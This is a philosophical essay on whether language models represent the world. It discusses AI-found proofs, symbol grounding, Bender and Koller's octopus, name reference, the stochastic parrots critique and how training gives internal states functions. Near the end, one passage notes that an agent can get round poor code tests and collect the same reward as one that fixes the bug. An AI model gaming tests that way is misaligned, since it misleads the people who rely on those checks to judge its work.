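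A non-mental explanation makes a mental one unnecessary only if it competes with the mental explanation and is better. "It's just multiplying matrices" usually doesn't compete, just as explaining why someone opened an umbrella by describing their neurons doesn't deny that they believed it was raining. Grzankowski and colleagues think some explanations do compete. For example, a model's training text is full of people describing their experiences, which plausibly explains why a model can produce such descriptions without having any experiences.

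Memorisation is the sceptic's best candidate because it competes with the claim that the model worked out the answer. If a model copied the answer to a sum from its training text, we have no reason to say that it added the numbers. Whether memorisation is the better explanation depends on the case, and recent mathematics includes examples on both sides.

### Proofs that nobody had written

Retrieval explains one apparent success in mathematics. In October 2025 OpenAI's Kevin Weil announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. *OpenAI claims it solved an 80-year-old math problem* (2026) recounts that the model had found solutions that were already in the literature.

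Memorised text can't explain how an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Erdős posed in 1946 about how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* reported that the solution came from a straightforward query to a chatbot, and that experts called the method "clever" and "elegant".

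The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 is an even clearer case. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true or false for *n* variables satisfies a list of conditions such as "*x* or *y* or not *z*". Trying every choice takes up to 2ⁿ steps, and the hypothesis was that every method needs a number of steps that grows exponentially with *n*. OpenAI's model found a method that takes roughly exp(*n*/√log *n*) steps (Aaronson, 2026), so the exponent eventually falls below any fixed fraction of *n*. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives another refutation, discovered by an internal Claude model. Both companies had their proofs checked in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step.

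No text contained these proofs. Researchers had long built other results on the assumption that the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) was true, so a model that merely repeated the literature would have been more likely to repeat that assumption. Nor could a model have found the answer by generalising from examples of the algorithm running. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that even the faster version of OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility unless the problem has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables or clauses, far more than any computer could store. No run will ever show the algorithm's advantage, so establishing it takes a general argument.

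The models may have recombined techniques they had read about, and Henry Yuen's account of another result partly supports this. In 2016 Yuen proved that when two players with quantum devices play many copies of certain games at once, their chance of winning them all falls at least polynomially, but he left open whether it falls exponentially. An OpenAI model has now proved that it does. Yuen writes in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* that the proof starts where the 2016 paper stopped but goes beyond the limits of its strategy. Human mathematicians also work this way. If recombination includes finding a route that the expert on the problem had missed for years, it seems wrong to treat it as an alternative to reasoning.

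Even with a great many attempts, models couldn't solve long-standing problems by blind search. They may have made many attempts. Willison (2026) noted that when OpenAI published solutions to ten such problems, it didn't say how many others its model had tried and failed to solve. Quanta Magazine reports that 10,000 agents worked on the blowup of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. But with a vocabulary of 250,000 tokens, the number of possible texts 10,000 tokens long has about 54,000 digits. Something had to direct the search towards promising steps, and a proof checker can't do that if it only checks whether a finished proof is valid.

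The proofs therefore rule out look-up tables as a general explanation and make shallow rules very implausible in these cases. They are much weaker evidence about representation, as Yetman's example of a driver called Maha shows. Maha leaves work by a familiar route, then has to collect the children from school, and arrives with them. Maha may have used a mental map, but might also have tried every road or followed a habit of turning right that happens to lead there. We would have to look inside Maha's head to find out. Similarly, a proof shows that a system reached a result, but not which activations, if any, carried information about a formula or what those activations did. Some of the work may also have happened outside the activations, in notes, programs and messages between agents.

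Mathematics is also a special case because a system might construct a proof by tracking which formulas follow from which, and some philosophers would say that mathematics involves nothing more. Nobody would say the same about cats, because a model could track exactly which sentences about cats follow from which others, and we could still ask what connects those sentences to the animal.

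## Can a system that has only read text be about anything outside text?

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols inside a computer could mean anything in themselves, rather than only to the people who read them. He called this the symbol grounding problem. Grounding is whatever connects a symbol or an internal state to the thing it is about. In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Coelho Mollo and Millière retell Harnad's main illustration, in which someone who knows no language tries to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Looking up a string of characters leads the learner only to more strings, never to the things they refer to, such as a horse.

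Harnad was thinking of older AI programs, which manipulated discrete symbols according to written rules. A language model computes with lists of numbers, and these aren't arbitrary in the way the word "horse" is, because words that people use in similar ways get similar lists. But the lists come from text, so we can still ask what connects any of them to horses.

### The octopus and the catapult

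In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) argue that a system trained only on the form of language can't learn its meaning. Form is the observable side of language, such as marks on a page. They define meaning as a set of pairs (*e*, *i*), where *e* is an expression and *i* is something a speaker can use *e* to communicate. Understanding an expression means getting from *e* to *i*. When someone says "Open the window!", for example, *e* is a string of letters or sounds and *i* concerns a real window. Training text contains only the *e*'s, which they argue isn't enough to learn the pairs.

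They illustrate this with a story about two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, who chat by telegraph over an underwater cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable. It can't see the islands and knows no English, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns, and in time it can predict how one islander will reply to the other. It then cuts the cable and starts answering in that islander's place.

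The octopus manages small talk, which only has to be coherent. Then the remaining islander invents a coconut catapult, sends detailed instructions for building one and asks for suggestions. The octopus doesn't know what "rope" and "coconut" refer to, so it couldn't build a catapult even if it had the materials. It replies "Cool idea, great job!", because the other islander often said that when ropes and nails came up. The inventor may be satisfied with this reply, but only by reading a meaning into it. Finally, a bear chases the inventor, who grabs some sticks and begs for help making a weapon. The octopus has nothing useful to offer. GPT-2 generated "You're not going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller gave it a similar plea.

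Current chat models give sensible advice about both bears and catapults, so the story has turned out to be a poor forecast of what models would be unable to do. This may be partly because developers no longer train models only on form. Bender and Koller also imagine a model that learns from Java programs without seeing what the programs do when they run. A coding agent that runs its programs and receives the results gets some of what that model lacked. But good advice doesn't prove that a model's states are about catapults, because the advice might come from having learned how sentences about catapults relate to each other.

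### Which premise carries the weight?

Applied to internal states, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

- A text-only model receives nothing but the forms of words.
- Forms can't connect a system's internal states to things outside language.
- A state with no connection to a thing isn't about that thing.
- So a text-only model has no states about things outside language.

It is hard to deny that a state needs some connection to a thing to be about it, and a text-only model by definition receives only forms. The argument therefore depends on the claim that forms can't supply that connection. The dictionary example shows only that the learner couldn't come to know what the characters refer to. The learner's states might still be connected to horses, because people who had seen horses wrote the dictionary, and the entry has that history whether or not the learner knows about it.

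Harnad has a good answer to this in a Skywritings post, *Vector Grounding?* (2023). He accepts that most words are grounded indirectly, through other words. "Apple" is directly grounded for someone who can recognise and handle apples. Harnad and colleagues found that about 1,000 directly grounded words would be enough to define all the others in a dictionary. On this view, blind people can learn about colour from sighted people because they have already grounded other words in their own experience. A text-only model has no directly grounded words to start from, so its definitions are circular.

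The most common counterexample, that we can think about quarks and ancient cities we know only from books, doesn't refute this version of the argument. Everyone who thinks about such things has also handled ordinary objects like cups and stones. No human has had language without any direct contact with the world, so human cases can't show whether the starting set is necessary.

But the circularity of definitions shows only that definitions alone can't connect words to the world. The causal history of the text might supply what they lack, so circularity isn't a sufficient reason for Harnad's requirement. The requirement is more plausible as a condition on understanding, and Harnad does ask what words mean "to" a model. Coelho Mollo and Millière set understanding aside and ask only whether a model's states represent things. Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, go further and deny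 that there is a symbol grounding problem.

### Does a causal chain through text count?

On many causal theories, a thought about cats is about cats because cats cause such thoughts in the right way. Cats don't directly cause anything in a text-only model. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that cats cause people to write about cats, and that training on this writing causes the model's cat-related activations, so cats are still an indirect cause of those activations.

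The difficulty is that the chain has many links, and the activations are connected to all of them. In a text-only model, the world can affect the activations only through text. It follows mathematically that

*I*(world, activations) ≤ *I*(text, activations)

where *I* is mutual information. Suppose that a cat is present half the time, that a written report is right about this 90% of the time, and that an activation matches the report 90% of the time. The activation then matches the facts with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. It carries 0.53 bits of information about the report but only 0.32 about the cat. If a state represented whatever it carried most information about, a text-only model could never represent a cat in preference to a report of one.

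However, the same inequality applies to us. Cats affect our brains only through our senses, so our brain states carry at least as much information about what happens at our eyes and ears as they do about cats. Nobody concludes from this that we can think only about our retinas. Any theory on which we can think about cats must explain why a thought is about the cat rather than the retinal activity it causes, and a similar explanation might apply to models. The causal reply answers the objection that models have no connection to the world, but it doesn't explain why a model's state is about the cat rather than the word "cat".

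Training connects a model's general state for cats with real cats, through what people have written about them. But when someone types "The cat sat on the", there is usually no particular cat that the prompt is about. Similarly, a person reading a novel has an idea of a cat that comes from real cats, even though the cat in the story doesn't exist. Unicorns are harder to explain, because no unicorn ever caused anyone to write about one, but causal theories of human thought have the same problem.

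Goldstein and Levinstein's second reply is that causal theories have to allow for other causal arrangements anyway. In an example they borrow from Stampe, a fall in air pressure moves a barometer's needle and also brings on a storm. The needle represents the storm, although neither causes the other. If this is right, representation doesn't even require a causal chain that starts with the thing represented.

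The barometer is a risky example. Its needle is more closely tied to air pressure than to the storm, and the main reason to say it represents the storm is that people use barometers to predict storms. Harnad wanted to exclude exactly this kind of meaning, which depends on an interpreter. The example shows that indirect connections can carry information, but few sceptics would deny that.

Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore treat the causal connection as only half of an answer. They distinguish five things that people call grounding, which *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?* (Cojocariu, 2026) summarises. A representation might be connected to perceptions and movements, to other words, to a common understanding between speakers, to a body of knowledge, or to the thing it represents. The question here concerns the last of these, referential grounding. They argue that it requires a state to carry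 information about something, possibly through a long causal chain, and that evolution, learning or training must have selected the state for carrying that information. The second condition could explain why a state is about the cat and not the word "cat", if training does select for tracking cats.

Harnad replied that they had missed the difference between direct and indirect grounding. Cojocariu agrees with them that referential grounding is the relevant kind but argues that the problem remains unsolved.

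### Guessing what produced the text

Bender and Koller say that the octopus has no way of "hypothesizing and testing" what the islanders mean. Goldstein and Levinstein disagree, arguing that a clever enough octopus could ask what sort of world would produce these messages, just as scientists explain what they observe by forming hypotheses about things too small to see. If it came across an underwater version of Wikipedia, it could guess who writes such articles and what they are writing about.

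The octopus could test these guesses too. If it guesses that coconuts are hard and heavy, it should expect the islanders to write about cracking them open rather than folding them. Each message it predicts correctly is slight evidence for its guess. Training on text tests a model's predictions in the same way, since each new token shows how good the last prediction was.

Hypotheses can also refer to things that nobody has knowingly observed. Before anyone had knowingly seen Neptune, astronomers could think about it as whatever was disturbing the orbit of Uranus. But they already had ideas of a planet and an orbit. Harnad could say that a model's hypotheses must also be made of ideas, and that all of a text-only model's ideas are ungrounded. Without any grounded ideas, a hypothesis would describe only a structure, which many different worlds could share.

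Goldstein and Levinstein admit that there is little direct evidence that models form explicit hypotheses about the world. They cite Shai and colleagues' finding that small models track the hidden states of the processes that generated their training data. This is good evidence that learning to predict symbols can lead a model to track something about the process that produces them. But these processes were abstract sets of states, with no further nature for a model to get right or wrong. The finding therefore can't show whether a model could represent a coconut or only something that plays the same role in the text.

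Goldstein and Levinstein find it "quite unclear" whether the octopus represents the catapult, but they say it clearly carries information about the catapult because it can reliably predict what each islander will say about it. But in the story, the octopus resorts to a stock reply because it can't predict such things. Its states probably do carry some information about the catapult, but only because it has just received a detailed description of one.

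They think it unclear whether the octopus meets their other conditions. It may have no internal states for the catapult that affect its predictions, mirror the catapult's structure or were selected to track it, and it may be unable to reason about how a different catapult would behave. These doubts are reasonable, so the reply to the grounding argument shows only that having nothing but text doesn't prevent a system from representing the world. To show that a particular model does represent it, we need evidence about that model.

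The octopus is also an imperfect stand-in for a model. It overhears only two people, whereas a model trains on trillions of words about physics, geography and many other subjects. But the octopus can see and handle objects, which a text-only model cannot. It has pulled on seaweed and prised open shells, and it might connect words like "pull" and "open" to that experience.

### What makes a name refer?

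Many philosophers have approached grounding through the words that models produce, especially names. Suppose Lucy has never heard of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano. She reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, which Gödel actually proved, and repeats this to her teacher. She has said something false about Peano, although she has never met him and her only belief about him is wrong. Her use of the name refers to Peano because she picked it up from people who used it for him.

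Hattiangadi and Schoubye take this example from Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen, who think language models could refer in the same way. A model's training text consists of "forms with particular histories of meaningful use", and those histories can determine what the forms refer to. On this view, Bender and Koller are right that form alone doesn't fix reference, but wrong to suppose that models receive only form. Whether a model's words refer would then depend on whether the model belongs to the linguistic community whose words it uses.

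Steffen Koch reaches a similar conclusion from Saul Kripke's theory that a name refers through a chain of uses going back to when someone first gave it. Koch argues that names in a model's output refer to what they normally refer to, and suggests ways to extend this to words for natural and social kinds. Green (2025), in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning (Reply to Koch)*, finds this argument needlessly controversial and, even if it succeeds, limited in scope. Green appeals instead to what J. L. Austin called phatic acts, which consist of producing words from a vocabulary according to a grammar. Green argues that models perform such acts, and that words used in this way carry their usual meaning.

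Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that words need a speaker's intentions to have meaning. If Sita says "A bat is stuck in the window", meaning the animal, but the thing stuck there is a cricket bat, what she said is false, even if everyone else assumes she meant the cricket bat. So her intention helps determine what the word means. Borrowing a name also takes an intention, as Kripke himself held. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark isn't referring to the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen answer that a speaker needs little more than an intention to be part of a linguistic community. They admit that they have no clear argument that models can have this intention, but they see none that models can't.

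Hattiangadi and Schoubye offer several arguments that a language model's words can't be about anything outside text. One is that a model encodes "bat" as the same list of numbers whether it means the animal or the piece of sports equipment. That is true of the initial embedding, but not of the activations in later layers, which also depend on the preceding words. Their own account of intention is also fairly undemanding. A speaker implicitly intends to talk about the animal if her representation of it explains why she says "bat". A model with an internal representation of the animal that explained why it wrote "bat" would seem to come close to meeting this standard. Their argument about words therefore depends on whether models have internal representations, and can't be used to show that they don't.

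They also imagine a community whose language, English*, has exactly the same sentences as English but with very different meanings. A model trained on that community's writings would end up with the same weights as one trained on ours. They conclude that a model's output isn't sensitive to meaning. But the example shows only that nothing inside the model determines what its words refer to. A causal theorist can reply that history determines this, just as it determines which of two identical photographs is of Judy and which is of her twin.

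A more radical response is to explain meaning without reference. In *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, Arai and Tsugawa (2024) base meaning on the inferences speakers accept, and propose that truth for language models is a matter of consensus. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that patterns of inference aren't enough to give even the word "and" its meaning. The rule that "A and B" is true only when A and B are both true has the same form as the behaviour of a switch that turns on only when both inputs are on. The rule gives the meaning of "and" only if A and B already express something that can be true or false.

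Even if Koch, or Mandelkern and Linzen, are right that a model's words refer, it doesn't follow that any of its activations do. Lederman and Mahowald point out that if a page of a biography blows into a photocopier and the machine copies it by accident, the word "Shakespeare" on the copy still refers to the poet. Nothing inside the photocopier is about Shakespeare. Internal states can also be about something without any words, as a toad's states are about its prey. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that if a model's states are about the world and help to produce its text, then the text is about the world too.

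### Names that nobody has used before

To test how far the comparison with a photocopier holds, Lederman and Mahowald start with a program that copies single words at random from its training text. Each word still refers, but if the program happens to produce "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the sentence as a whole means no more than the same letters blown into sand by the wind. If a program instead takes real sentences and swaps the names, it may produce "Plato was born in 1564", which is false but meaningful because the program reliably preserves the structure of the original. They argue that language models similarly preserve whether text makes sense to a reader, since they produce sensible text when trained on sensible text and would produce gibberish if trained on gibberish.

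This can't explain names that a model makes up. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, make up a new name for that person and give some facts. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who was born in the 18th century, attacked the French monarchy in a famous pamphlet, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but no text in the training data used it for him. In another version of the task, a model draws a new picture out of keyboard characters, then names and describes the picture's parts, which didn't exist until the model drew them.

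If models have no intentions, the reference of these names has to come from some person's intentions, and Lederman and Mahowald reject each candidate:

- People who rate a model's answers during training might supply the intentions, but models without this training also produce text that seems meaningful.
- So might its creators. But two teams could build the same model, one to chat and the other only to measure how probable sentences are, and it would be odd if only the first model's words referred.
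- The user might intend the new name to refer to whoever the text describes. But a random process could produce the same prompt by chance.
- Readers are the most promising candidates, but this is too generous. If a species of frog evolved a croak that sounded like "rain" and made it only before rain, readers could learn about the weather from it, but the frogs wouldn't be speaking English.

If the model itself has beliefs and intentions, its new name for Robespierre is easy to explain. The model named him the way people name things, by intending to use the name for him. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that new names provide some evidence that models have such states, at least as interpretationists understand them. They also have some sympathy for the alternative view that the new names don't refer to anything.

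"Marion Starlight" might also be short for a description made of old words, which could inherit their meanings. But the description also fits Saint-Just, who served on the Committee and went to the guillotine with Robespierre. If the name refers to Robespierre in particular, something other than the published description has to make it so, and an internal state is an obvious candidate. Experimenters could test this in the same way as the spider and the ant. If a state for Robespierre is active while a model writes the biography, they could replace it with one for Saint-Just and see whether later details change to match. This would provide evidence about the model's internal states that the text alone can't.

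### What do images add?

Goldstein and Levinstein's last reply to sceptics is that many models now take images as well as text. GPT-4o and Gemini process both in a shared space, so a picture of a cat and the word "cat" can be represented in related ways. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that even if sceptics were right about text-only models, they would gain little, because models with nearly the same design can take sensory input.

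This is a fair point about the future of the grounding argument, but it doesn't apply to all of the paper's evidence. Many of the results about structure and world models come from GPT-3, Llama-2 and Othello-GPT, which never received an image. If those models required images to represent anything outside text, the results would need a different interpretation.

Training on images doesn't guarantee grounding either. One way to do it is to show a model pictures with captions and have it predict whether each pair belongs together. This teaches it which patterns of pixels go with which words. In a later blog post, also called *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière say that such a model still needs the right history of learning to represent more than "patterns in pixel space". Photographs also reach a model through people, who decide what to photograph. Photographs do preserve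 some properties, such as shape, more directly than sentences do, but this leaves open why the model's state is about the cat in a picture and not the pixels.

If images ground a model's state for "cat", this could help with much else, because Harnad's minimal set suggests that a modest number of grounded states might support the rest. But it would work only if the state that responds to pictures of cats is also the one the model uses when it reads about cats. Some features in Claude 3 Sonnet do respond to the same thing in text and images. However, the "Spanish" direction affected only some of the tasks that depend on knowing a passage's language, so a model might also have separate states for cats in pictures and cats in stories. How far grounding spreads therefore depends on how robust the model's representations are.

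How much image input helps also depends on the subject. Photographs can show coconuts, ropes and catapults, but not how heavy a coconut feels, how much a bite hurts or what a mortgage is. A model with image input could ground its states about weight, pain and mortgages only indirectly. People are in much the same position with mortgages, but they feel weight and pain directly. So image input probably grounds some of a model's states directly and others through their connections to those, and it may not help with some states at all.

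Robots could connect a model more closely to the world outside text, but attaching a body to a language model isn't enough. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a language model doesn't become better able to refer to things just by passing commands to a separate system that moves an arm. They contrast this with recent models such as Google's Gemini Robotics, which are trained on a combination of images, language, the position of the robot's body and records of its movements. Training preserves some of such a model's internal states because they help the robot do things like pick up the right object. Harnad would still want an autonomous robot with something like a human range of abilities. But a state that helps a robot find and grasp a coconut is more plausibly about coconuts than one that only helps predict the word.

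## Does being trained to predict words rule out representing the world?

Text may connect a language model to cats, but pretraining rewards the model for predicting the next token, whether or not what the text says about cats is true. The best-known objection along these lines comes from Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021). *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* ("stochastic" means involving chance) describes a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, based on how likely the forms are to occur together but "without any reference to meaning".

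### The task and the method

We can read the passage as a claim about the task developers set a model or about the method the model uses to perform it. Two students could have the same task, predicting the answers printed at the back of a maths textbook, but use very different methods. One might notice that most answers are small whole numbers and guess accordingly, while the other solves the problems.

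The passage correctly describes the pretraining task. It also describes the method used by older programs called n-gram models, which predict each word from the few words before it by counting which words followed them in the training text. Whether it also describes how a large neural network predicts words is an empirical question, which we can't answer from the task alone.

Bender, Gebru and colleagues argue that a language model's text can't be based on any model of the world or of the reader's mind, because "the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener". This is a reason to doubt that a language model intends to communicate, but a much weaker reason to deny that it has a world model, since a system could learn how things are arranged without sharing thoughts with anyone.

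They also had some direct evidence of how models reached their answers, because tests had shown models like BERT relying on shallow cues. This was a fair criticism of the models of the time, but applying it to later models requires new tests.

Bender has continued to defend the view. The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a 'stochastic parrot'* reports a lecture in which Bender said that when a model's output is correct, "that is just by chance", and compared the model to a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives random answers. Taken literally, this is wrong, because the toy's answers have nothing to do with the question, whereas a model that names the right capital for country after country isn't guessing. A better version of the remark is that if training rewards only prediction, a model's true answers may be accidental in the way a parrot's can be. A parrot that always squawks "Nice weather!"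 is right on sunny days only by accident, because nobody taught it to squawk only when the sun was out.

### Four replies

Goldstein and Levinstein reply that the parrots argument would also count against people, who learn a great deal by picking up statistical patterns. Futrell and Mahowald similarly argue that learning from strings of text doesn't limit a model to representing strings, just as learning language from sound doesn't limit us to representing sounds. This is a good argument against the general rule that a system can represent only the kind of thing it learns from, and it doesn't depend on any experiments on models. But a defender of the parrots argument doesn't need that rule, because they can argue that what matters is what the learning is for, not how it happens. A child who learns which berries cause stomach aches has a use for facts about berries. It is less clear that a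 system that only has to predict what people write has a use for those facts.

They also reply that representing the world could be a good way to predict text. Some grasp of physics, for example, would help a model predict the words of a physics textbook. Suppose a text says, "The jug weighs 2 kg empty. With 5 kg of water in it, it weighs". A model that predicts only that a digit comes next might give "7" a probability of 0.1, for an error of −ln 0.1 = 2.30. A model that tracks the weights might give it 0.9, for an error of 0.11. Training pushes a model towards the lower error.

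However, training favours a representation of the world only if nothing simpler predicts the text as well. The models trained on shortest routes through Manhattan predicted legal turns almost perfectly without a coherent map. The argument alone therefore shows that prediction can lead to representation, but Goldstein and Levinstein rely on studies of activations to show that it has done so in a particular model.

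They also list abilities that developers didn't deliberately train, such as GPT-3's ability to pick up a new task from a few examples. If a prompt gives Einstein's nationality and then Gandhi's, the model is more likely to answer with a nationality when it reaches Marie Curie. This reply doesn't depend on the evidence about activations, but it is the weakest of the replies. Lists with a repeated pattern are common in ordinary text, so training on prediction rewards a model for continuing them. Millière and Buckner note that researchers can often trace apparently new abilities back to the training data. For instance, plausible chess moves are not very surprising from a model whose training text included thousands of chess games. A new ability may also have nothing to do with the world outside text.

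Evidence of structure inside the models is the most direct reply to the claim that being trained to predict words rules out representing the world. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced "spider" with "ant" in a model's activations, its answer changed from 8 legs to 6, which we wouldn't expect from a system that only stitched familiar phrases together. We can't tell from this result whether the "spider" state is about spiders or about the way people write about them.

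### The redescription fallacy

Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for a common argument that because pretraining minimises errors in predicting tokens, a model only predicts tokens, and so can't do anything as sophisticated as reasoning. They identify two mistakes. The argument leaves out the later training that prepares models for other work, and it treats the objective that shaped a system as a full description of what the system does. Natural selection favours owls that leave more descendants, but owls also do other things, such as seeing in the dark, that help them leave descendants.

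Pointing to later training can't defend models that had none, such as Othello-GPT. The mistake about objectives matters more because it affects the argument even for those models.

Some arguments that training limits what a model can represent are not fallacious. Millière and Buckner allow that a model's objective and data plausibly constrain what it can represent. According to teleosemantics, what a state is about depends on what it was selected to do. If training selected a state only because it helped predict text, then perhaps the state is only about text, however capable the system is.

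### How training could give a state a function

A heart's function is to pump blood, and the thumping noise it makes is a side effect. On the standard view, as *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) describes it, pumping is the function because it is what the heart is there for, and natural selection explains why. In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Williams (2025) takes from Nicholas Shea three processes that can give a disposition a function in this way: natural selection, helping an individual to survive, and learning from feedback. Williams proposes that training can also give functions to a language model's dispositions.

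We can see how by following one weight, *w*, that helps to compute one activation, *a*. If *w* affects the prediction only through *a*, gradient descent changes it to

*w*′ = *w* − η · (∂*L*/∂*a*) · (∂*a*/∂*w*)

where *L* is the prediction error and η sets the size of the step. The two fractions measure how much the error changes with the activation, and how much the activation changes with the weight. Suppose the text is "The cat purred" and the model has just processed "The cat". If a small rise in *a* would lower the error by half as much, the first fraction is −0.5. If a small rise in *w* raises *a* by twice as much, the second is 2. With η at 0.01, the weight goes up by 0.01. It goes up because of what the activation does for the prediction. If the activation made no difference to the error, the first fraction would be zero and the weight would stay where it was. Such an activation might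 still carry information, but only as a side effect, like the noise of the heart.

The formula also helps with a gap in Goldstein and Levinstein's account. They say that training gives functions to weights, but they hypothesize that activations represent the world. Training can't preserve an activation, which lasts for a single prediction, but it preserves weights because of the activations they produce. Similarly, natural selection preserved an inherited mechanism in toads rather than any particular firing of a neuron, and each firing has its function because the mechanism exists to produce firings like it. Developers also release some models and discard others, but choosing a whole model for its overall performance doesn't give any particular state a function.

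Mutations are random, whereas gradient descent changes each weight in the direction that lowers the error. Goldstein and Levinstein think this difference is irrelevant because both processes create a goal and a distinction between normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it. This seems right. A darts player who misses to the right and then aims further left also improves in a directed way, and still acquires a skill at hitting the target.

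A bigger difference is that natural selection works on populations in which some variants leave more offspring than others, while gradient descent adjusts a single network. If functions required competition between variants, gradient descent wouldn't create them. Gradient descent is more like learning than evolution, so the argument would be stronger if it relied on theories in which learning can create functions.

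### Cats, or text about cats?

Suppose an experimenter rolls a small dark pellet past a toad, and the toad snaps at it. On Neander's theory, the toad's state represents a small, dark, moving thing, so the state is accurate. Williams, following Shea, discusses a frog in a similar position and asks why the habit of snapping persisted. It persisted because the small dark things were usually flies, or at least nutritious. On this view, the state represents a fly or food, and snapping at the pellet is a mistake.

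Suppose a state is active when a model processes text about cats, and makes words like "purred" more probable. Neander proposes that a state represents what it has the function of responding to. On that view, the obvious candidate for what this state represents is a pattern in text, since the model receives only text. Shea's approach at first looks more promising for showing that the state represents cats, since "purred" was a good prediction partly because cats purr.

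But the comparison with the toad is weaker here, because pretraining rewards a model for predicting text about cats even when the text is false. The toad gets no such reward from the pellet, since only food nourishes it. If people keep writing that cats always land on their feet, "feet" will be a good prediction no matter how many cats land on their backs.

Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków but hardly anyone hears about it for a while. A model continues "The capital city of Poland is" with "Warsaw". The model has failed if its task is to name the capital, but succeeded if its task is to predict what people write. Williams argues that prediction is the task for a model that has only been pretrained, because pretraining would never have selected against a false continuation that people were likely to write.

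### What the available answers cost

It is hard to say which feature of text the "cat" state would represent if it were only about text, even though that reading would fit the training objective. The toad's trigger is easy to describe without mentioning food. But some features in Claude 3 Sonnet respond to the same thing in several languages and in pictures, and the English word "cat", the French word "chat" and a photograph of a cat have little in common except their connection to cats. We might say that the state represents "text or images about cats", but we would still need to mention cats to describe the pattern.

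This answer also has consequences for models trained on other kinds of data. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a brain implant that records everything a person senses and does from birth. A model then learns to predict the next few seconds of recordings from millions of people. Its data would include far more about cats than any library, but its training would reward it only for predicting recordings. If predicting text limits a model to representing text, then this model could represent only recordings. Someone who accepts the text-only answer would probably have to accept this too, and so couldn't expect richer data to let a model represent the world.

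A second answer is that a part can have a different function from the whole. An owl's eyes are for seeing, even though natural selection favoured them because they helped owls leave descendants. Similarly, a model's overall task could be to predict text while one of its internal states has the function of tracking cats, because tracking cats improves the predictions. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest this, and Williams describes how it might work. To imitate a writer who is bad at geography, a model might first represent a country's true capital and then change its answer to a likely mistake. The model's representation of the capital would be accurate even though its output was false.

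We need evidence for this answer in each case, because a model might rely only on patterns among words. Williams discusses an experiment by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, who found that some models answer questions about capitals by adding a particular list of numbers to their activations. The list from a question about Poland also took a model from "China" to "Beijing" and from "Somalia" to "Mogadishu", though in 37% of cases such an edit had no effect. The models were evidently using some relation between countries and capitals, but it could have been a relation between two groups of names rather than between places.

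To separate these possibilities, Williams proposes editing a model's activations to match either the real relation or the statistics of the names more closely. These differ because, for example, "Australia" probably occurs more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra". If a model has only been pretrained, whichever edit improves its text predictions more would show which match it relies on. Chen and colleagues did something similar for locations. They found that pushing two models' activations away from a city's true coordinates made the models worse at saying which country the city was in. But they didn't test a rival pattern based on words, and they scored the answers for factual accuracy, when the right standard for these models would have been how probable the answers were as text.

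Even Williams's experiment might rule out only crude statistics, such as which names tend to occur together. What people write immediately after "The capital of Australia is" matches the facts much better than those statistics do. The more closely a statistical pattern matches the facts, the fewer cases an experiment can use to tell the two apart.

We could also say that there is no fact about whether the state represents cats or text about them. *Making AI Intelligible* mentions Jerry Fodor's complaint that functions leave content indeterminate, and many people accept this indeterminacy in the case of the toad. It is harder to accept here because flies, food and small dark things are all part of the toad's surroundings, whereas the dispute about the model is over whether it represents cats or text about cats. If neither answer is correct, there may be no fact about whether the model's state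 is false in the story about Kraków. That would be a serious problem for Goldstein and Levinstein's claim that activations have truth conditions about the world.

### Does later training change the function?

*Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) notes that it is hard to find anything in pretraining alone that gives a model a function involving the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that training on human preferences can supply such a function, because it favours internal states that contribute to accurate answers. Williams agrees. If people reject an answer because it is false, training selects against it for that reason, whereas pretraining includes no such step.

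However, Arai and Tsugawa object that the facts still reach the model only through people, who can distort them. Raters who haven't heard about the move to Kraków will prefer "Warsaw". When raters approve of a false answer, this training rewards it, just as pretraining rewards the usual text even when that text is false. Ratings are still an improvement because a rater can look up the capital before choosing, but the size of the improvement depends on how often raters check.

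When an automatic check runs an agent's code and rewards the agent if the tests pass, the reward doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the code. If the tests are poor, an agent can get round them and receive the same reward as one that fixes the bug. But some checks depend directly on the facts. An agent can open a file only if the file exists, so a state that tracks whether it exists helps the agent only when that state is correct, regardless of the documentation. This is very close to the toad's relation to food, and it makes a good case that some of an agent's states are about files and programs, not just text about them.

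The case that an agent represents cats is weaker, because it doesn't encounter any. At best, its "cat" state survives later training because it helps to produce accurate answers about cats. That could be enough to change the state's function. Penguins inherited their wings from birds that flew, but natural selection now preserves them for swimming. Later training can also give existing information a new use, as it did with the statements containing "not" in Laubrock's tests.

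A state might also survive later training because nothing disturbed it, and so gain no new function. Knowing that a chat model has had this training is therefore not enough. We would also need to know whether the training preserved or changed the "cat" state because that state contributed to true answers. If it did, a base model's "cat" state could be about text and a chat model's about cats even if the two were almost identical, and no experiment on their activations alone would reveal the difference.

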